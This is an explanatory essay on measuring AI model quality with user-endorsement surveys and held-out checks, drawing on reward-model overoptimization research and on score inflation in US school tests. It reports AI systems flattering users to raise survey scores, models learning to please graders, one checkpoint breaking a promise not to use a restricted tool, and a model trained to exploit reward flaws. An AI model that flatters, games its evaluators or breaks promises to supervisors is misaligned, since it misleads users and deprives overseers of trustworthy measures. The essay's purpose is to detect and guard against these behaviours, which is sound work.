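The mildest way to act on the survey is to require every candidate model to reach a fixed share of glad users, such as 75%, and then use other criteria to choose among those that pass. In the earlier example of 20 candidates, the survey rewards quality and flattery equally. If half of all candidates pass, the rule applies 0.69 nats of pressure, and passing candidates gain an average of 0.56 units each of quality and flattery, compared with 1.32 for the best of 20.

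Setting a pass mark for endorsement, rather than maximizing it, limits both the possible benefit to users and the possible harm. If a unit of flattery does half as much harm as a unit of quality does good, users gain 0.28 with a pass mark and 0.66 with maximization. If flattery does one and a half times as much harm, they lose 0.28 instead of 0.66. A pass mark is therefore most attractive to a developer that doesn't know how harmful the survey's errors are.

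The protection disappears if the developer chooses among the passing candidates by thumbs-up clicks or return visits, which probably favor flattery too. It also weakens if the mark rises with every launch, as it does when each new model must score at least as well as the current release. If new candidates vary around the last release as they did in the earlier example, this rule adds about 0.56 units of flattery per launch, or 2.8 after five launches. With a fixed mark, selection pressure falls as scores rise, and once candidates typically score two standard deviations above the mark, about 98% pass and the pressure is only 0.02 nats.

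A developer can cap a training reward in the same way, so that the assistant earns nothing extra once the predicted chance that the user will be glad exceeds 75%. The cap removes the incentive to push responses toward the extremes, where predictions are least reliable. But the assistant can still earn reward by using flattery to raise the prediction for a weak response from 50% to 75%.

### A second measure with different flaws

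A developer can act more forcefully on endorsement if it keeps another measure out of training and launch decisions. Some AI laboratories keep certain signals out of training to preserve them as checks. For endorsement, the check might be a panel of independent reviewers who read a random sample of conversations, or a test of how well people do a task without the assistant after using it for a few months.

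The odds formula implies that a pass on a held-out measure is as strong evidence as before, provided that training on the survey hasn't made bad candidates more likely to pass. That condition fails when both measures have the same flaw. Suppose the developer ships the candidate with the highest survey reading out of 20, which raises the reading by 2.64, half from quality and half from flattery. The held-out measure gives quality full weight and flattery a weight of w.

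| Weight of flattery in the held-out measure (w) | Gain on the survey | Gain on the held-out measure | Share of the survey gain that looks real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.64 | 1.98 | 75% |
| 1 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 100% |

The true share is 50% in every row. When w is 1, the second measure also shows the whole gain, and the developer is more confident than with the survey alone.

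The developer can estimate w by planting the flaw on purpose. It would instruct the current assistant to flatter people without changing the substance of its advice, give this version to a random group of users, and compare both measures with those of a control group. If the flattering version raises the survey by 4 points and the held-out measure by 3, w is about 0.75. The developer can then work out how much of a later gain came from flattery:

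F = (survey gain − held-out gain) / (1 − w).

With w = 0.75, a candidate that gains 2.64 on the survey and 2.31 on the held-out measure has gained 0.33/0.25 = 1.32 units of flattery. The correction becomes unreliable as w approaches 1, because dividing by 1 − w then turns a small error in either measurement into a large error in the estimate.

For this test to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point difference in a share near 75%, the developer needs about 3,300 survey answers from each group. It also has to flatter thousands of people on purpose, so it should keep the test short and confine it to conversations with little at stake. The developer can plant only the flaws it has thought of.

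A second source of evidence is the minority of conversations where someone can check the outcome, such as whether the code still runs or the television had 8K resolution. If both measures rate an assistant highly on tasks it got wrong, they share a flaw. The results may not apply to advice about a quarrel, but the check doesn't require deliberate flattery.

Two survey questions for the same users will tend to share flaws, however differently the developer words them, because an assistant that persuades a user that a bad outcome was good changes both answers. A held-out measure is safer if it comes from someone the assistant hasn't talked to.

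### Consulting the held-out measure less often

A held-out measure gradually becomes a target if the developer keeps looking at it and adjusting the assistant in response. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to reuse held-out data many times. The developer can access the held-out data only through an algorithm, which compares each result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two agree within a threshold, the developer sees only the training result. Otherwise, the developer sees the held-out result with a little random noise added, and this uses up one unit of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the developer needs new held-out data.

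The method works because an analyst who hasn't overfitted learns almost nothing about the held-out data. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of disagreements grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the method on data with random labels, where no classifier could truly beat chance. An analyst who reused an ordinary held-out set to choose features still got a classifier that seemed to beat chance on that set, but the false advantage disappeared with their algorithm.

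For endorsement, the natural use is to check each new reward model against a bank of past conversations and their one-month answers. Suppose the threshold is a 3-point gap between accuracy on the training answers and accuracy on the held-out ones. If a reward model predicts 78% of the training answers correctly and 77% of the held-out ones, the developer sees 78%. If it predicts 84% and 76%, the developer sees about 76% and uses up a unit of the budget.

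The method protects against fitting chance features of particular survey answers, but not against flattery, which raises the answers in both sets. It is less necessary in launch tests, where each candidate is shown to new users. The main danger there is that staff learn what raises survey scores and build it into the next candidate.

The developer can limit that by reporting only whether a candidate passed, which gives staff at most one bit of information per report. In the earlier example of 200 small design details, a team would need at least 200 of these reports to identify the best-scoring setting of every detail, or almost 17 years of monthly reports. A weekly chart broken down by topic could give the team the same information far sooner. But with only pass-or-fail reports, staff don't find out why a candidate failed, so they have to look for the cause in other ways, such as reading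 conversations.

### Refreshing the reward model

These limits suit a measure used mainly for monitoring. A developer that trains on predicted endorsement can also survey users of the newly trained assistant, update the reward model with their answers, and train again. This addresses responses unlike any in the original training data, which are probably the main reason the gold score falls in the synthetic experiments.

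*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes a prediction of the benefit. Suppose that training covers a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model. If the constants α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score. The total over k rounds is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

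so refreshing adds β·d·log k. Each round starts again on the steep early part of the curve. With the invented constants from before (α = 0.6, β = 0.2) and d = 7.4, the gold score is 1.48 with one round, 2.50 with two and 3.53 with four. The second round adds about 1.0 and the fourth only about 0.4.

The prediction is that refreshing doesn't change α, so it doesn't recover what the developer loses to ordinary noise in the reward model. Gao and colleagues warned that the prediction can hold only up to some number of rounds, because the formula fails at very short distances. They left the assumptions for others to test.

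Wolf and colleagues have since run a four-round test. In each round, the current language model wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better response in each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and optimized a small language model against it with PPO. After one round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence with every method they tried for combining the old and new comparisons, but the gains were small after the third round.

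The two choices that mattered most were which comparisons to train each proxy on and which model to start each round from. Training on all the comparisons collected so far beat using only the newest ones or a sample of fixed size, and restarting from the original language model was more reliable than continuing from the last round's model. The continued model overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth.

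This result is evidence against the assumption that distances add up, at least in this setting. It also matters for developers that build each release on the previous one, because a refreshed reward model may not undo a habit the assistant has already learned. But these are very small models, and 1,000 comparisons per round is below the roughly 2,000 at which reward models became useful in the 2022 experiments. Pooling may have helped so much partly because it gave the proxies enough data to pass a similar threshold.

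For endorsement, four rounds mean waiting at least four months for answers. Fresh answers also correct only the predictor. If the assistant has learned to talk people into being glad, the new answers will show that the persuasion works, and the updated reward model will favor it more accurately. Setting aside a fifth of the answers as a check reveals errors in the predictor, but the same persuasion would affect those answers too.

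### State tests and the nation's report card

American schools offer the closest real test of what happens when people are under pressure to raise one measure and a second measure is available for comparison. Since the 1990s, many states have attached consequences to their own achievement tests. In Texas, students had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected the evaluations, and sometimes the pay, of teachers and principals. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test, covers similar skills but has no such consequences.

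*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the Texas state test with gains on NAEP, the national assessment. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the racial or ethnic group, and by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. If real, the largest state gain would have moved a student from the middle of the 1994 distribution to about the 69th percentile, compared with about the 56th for the NAEP gain. The gap between white and black students also shrank on the state test, to about half the size of the gap on NAEP, which had grown slightly.

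The pressure may still have done some good. Fourth-grade math scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, considerably more than in the country as a whole. The state test exaggerated this gain too, but the gain was partly real. But in eighth-grade math and fourth-grade reading, Texas's NAEP gains were close to the national ones.

Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Scores on the state math test and a different math test correlated at 0.46 among individual students, but only at 0.02 among school averages. School averages on the researchers' own three tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88. The state score, which schools were under pressure to raise, had stopped distinguishing good schools from bad ones but still distinguished stronger students from weaker ones. This is only suggestive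 because the 20 schools were unrepresentative, and the researchers were reluctant to generalize. If endorsement behaves similarly, it could still identify the better of two conversations with one assistant after it has stopped identifying the better of two assistants.

Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP, according to Cech (2008) in *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB*. The expert, Daniel Koretz, had examined the state's gains with Sheila Barron in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998). Kentucky teachers credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills, as Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*.

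The federal No Child Left Behind law of 2002 spread such consequences to every state. A National Academies panel later found that the average learning gain from such programs shrinks to about 0.08 standard deviations when researchers measure it with outside tests such as NAEP, according to Education Week (2011).

Recent data show a smaller but persistent distortion. In *Two Watches* (2026), reardon, Ho and Min compared state and NAEP trends from 2009 to 2024, excluding cases where a state had changed its test. State scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores in each two-year period, compared with the equivalent of 0.09 to 0.17 for Texas reading in the 1990s.

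Part of any such difference may come from real progress on material that only the state test covers. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found that differences in skills and question format explained the extra gain on the Texas test for fourth graders but not for eighth graders. CRESST (2003), a testing research center, warned that simply comparing trends is useful only when the disparity is very large, and recommended identifying which aspects of performance had improved. A developer whose survey scores rise faster than its held-out measure should also identify what improved, since users may like something that the reviewers don't assess.

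The held-out measure is also noisy. NAEP tests about 1,750 students per state, grade and subject, and Reardon and colleagues estimate that only about half of the variation in its observed two-year trends is real. State tests cover nearly every student, so their trends are steadier. A state trend can therefore sometimes estimate true NAEP progress better than the observed NAEP trend does, once the researchers adjust for the fact that state trends usually exceed NAEP trends and correlate imperfectly with them. Estimates of that correlation range from 0.47 to 0.9, depending on the years and on how much error the researchers assume in the state scores.

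A developer could combine its measures in the same way, using a small reviewer panel to estimate how inflated a large survey's results are and then correcting them. This works as long as the inflation is fairly steady. Teachers respond to pressure over years and within limits, but a training run can change an assistant's behavior in days, so the developer would need to update the correction after every run that used endorsement as a reward.

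Organizations may not want to know how large the exaggeration is. Koretz told Cech that officials had often rebuffed researchers who asked to study their tests, and he wanted the law to require independent evaluations. A product team whose bonus depends on endorsement has the same reason to avoid a reviewer panel, so someone outside the team should run the panel.

### Why a predictable measure is easier to game

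*Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) argues that matching a test to the curriculum is not enough to prevent score inflation. Similarly, answers to a better-worded endorsement question may reflect true benefit more accurately before training and still become inaccurate afterwards.

Predictability matters more, because teachers can't prepare students in a way that inflates scores without knowing something about the coming test (Koretz, Education Week, 2008). Texas published its questions every year, and each new test closely resembled the last. On NAEP, each student answers only a sample from a much larger set of questions, and no school receives its own score. A developer could do the same by drawing survey questions at random from a large pool and withholding results for individual teams.

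A language model may also learn what its evaluators want without training on their scores. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and the research organization Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on beliefs about their graders. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and papers. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The training did not reward either style.

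The researchers then compared how often each copy used the style. If a model picked up a habit only because the documents mentioned it, the two copies would behave alike. If a model follows the grader, the copies differ, and a larger gap means it follows the grader more strongly. In checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, the gap in the grader's favor grew as reinforcement learning went on. Gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed comparatively flat and close to zero.

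The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish the task. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or finishing the task. This belief had much less effect on the early checkpoint.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose habits they already knew. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its rewards. That version had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This check resembles planting a flaw in a model to see whether a held-out measure detects it.

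The study's definition of a grader includes monitors in deployment as well as reward models. An assistant that has learned to please graders might therefore try to raise its scores on a survey kept out of its training, if it has read about the survey and treats it as a grader. Nobody has tested this with users' answers, and the experiment used dense fine-tuning on invented documents, which instills a belief much more strongly than a few articles on the web would. Still, keeping a measure out of training does not guarantee that it stays trustworthy.

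A developer could adapt the method by training one copy of the assistant to believe that the one-month survey favors reassurance and another to believe that it favors candor. If the two copies give different advice about the same quarrel, the assistant is tailoring its advice to the survey. Keeping the survey's details secret would also help, but then outsiders couldn't judge whether the survey question is good.

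### What developers do with wellbeing measures

Developers have mostly published accounts of tests and automated classifiers of conversations, and little about asking users about their conversations later. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard safety tests for new models. It had written guides that define good and bad responses in such conversations, and used them both to train its models and to measure the results.

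Using the same definitions for training and testing is reasonable if the definitions are right, and it gives the company a clear way to reduce a known harm. But a good score then shows mainly that the training worked as intended. If the guides omit some way in which an assistant makes people dependent, the test probably doesn't cover it either. OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction raises the same question, since the company hasn't said whether it will keep any part of that signal out of training.

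Anthropic's 2026 disempowerment study used its measure for observation. It estimated how often conversations risked weakening people's judgment and checked whether a standard preference model would make this worse. xAI trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic, but released the model with a published test showing that it was more sycophantic than its predecessor. The test, which was not part of the reward, revealed a problem, but it had no passing score.
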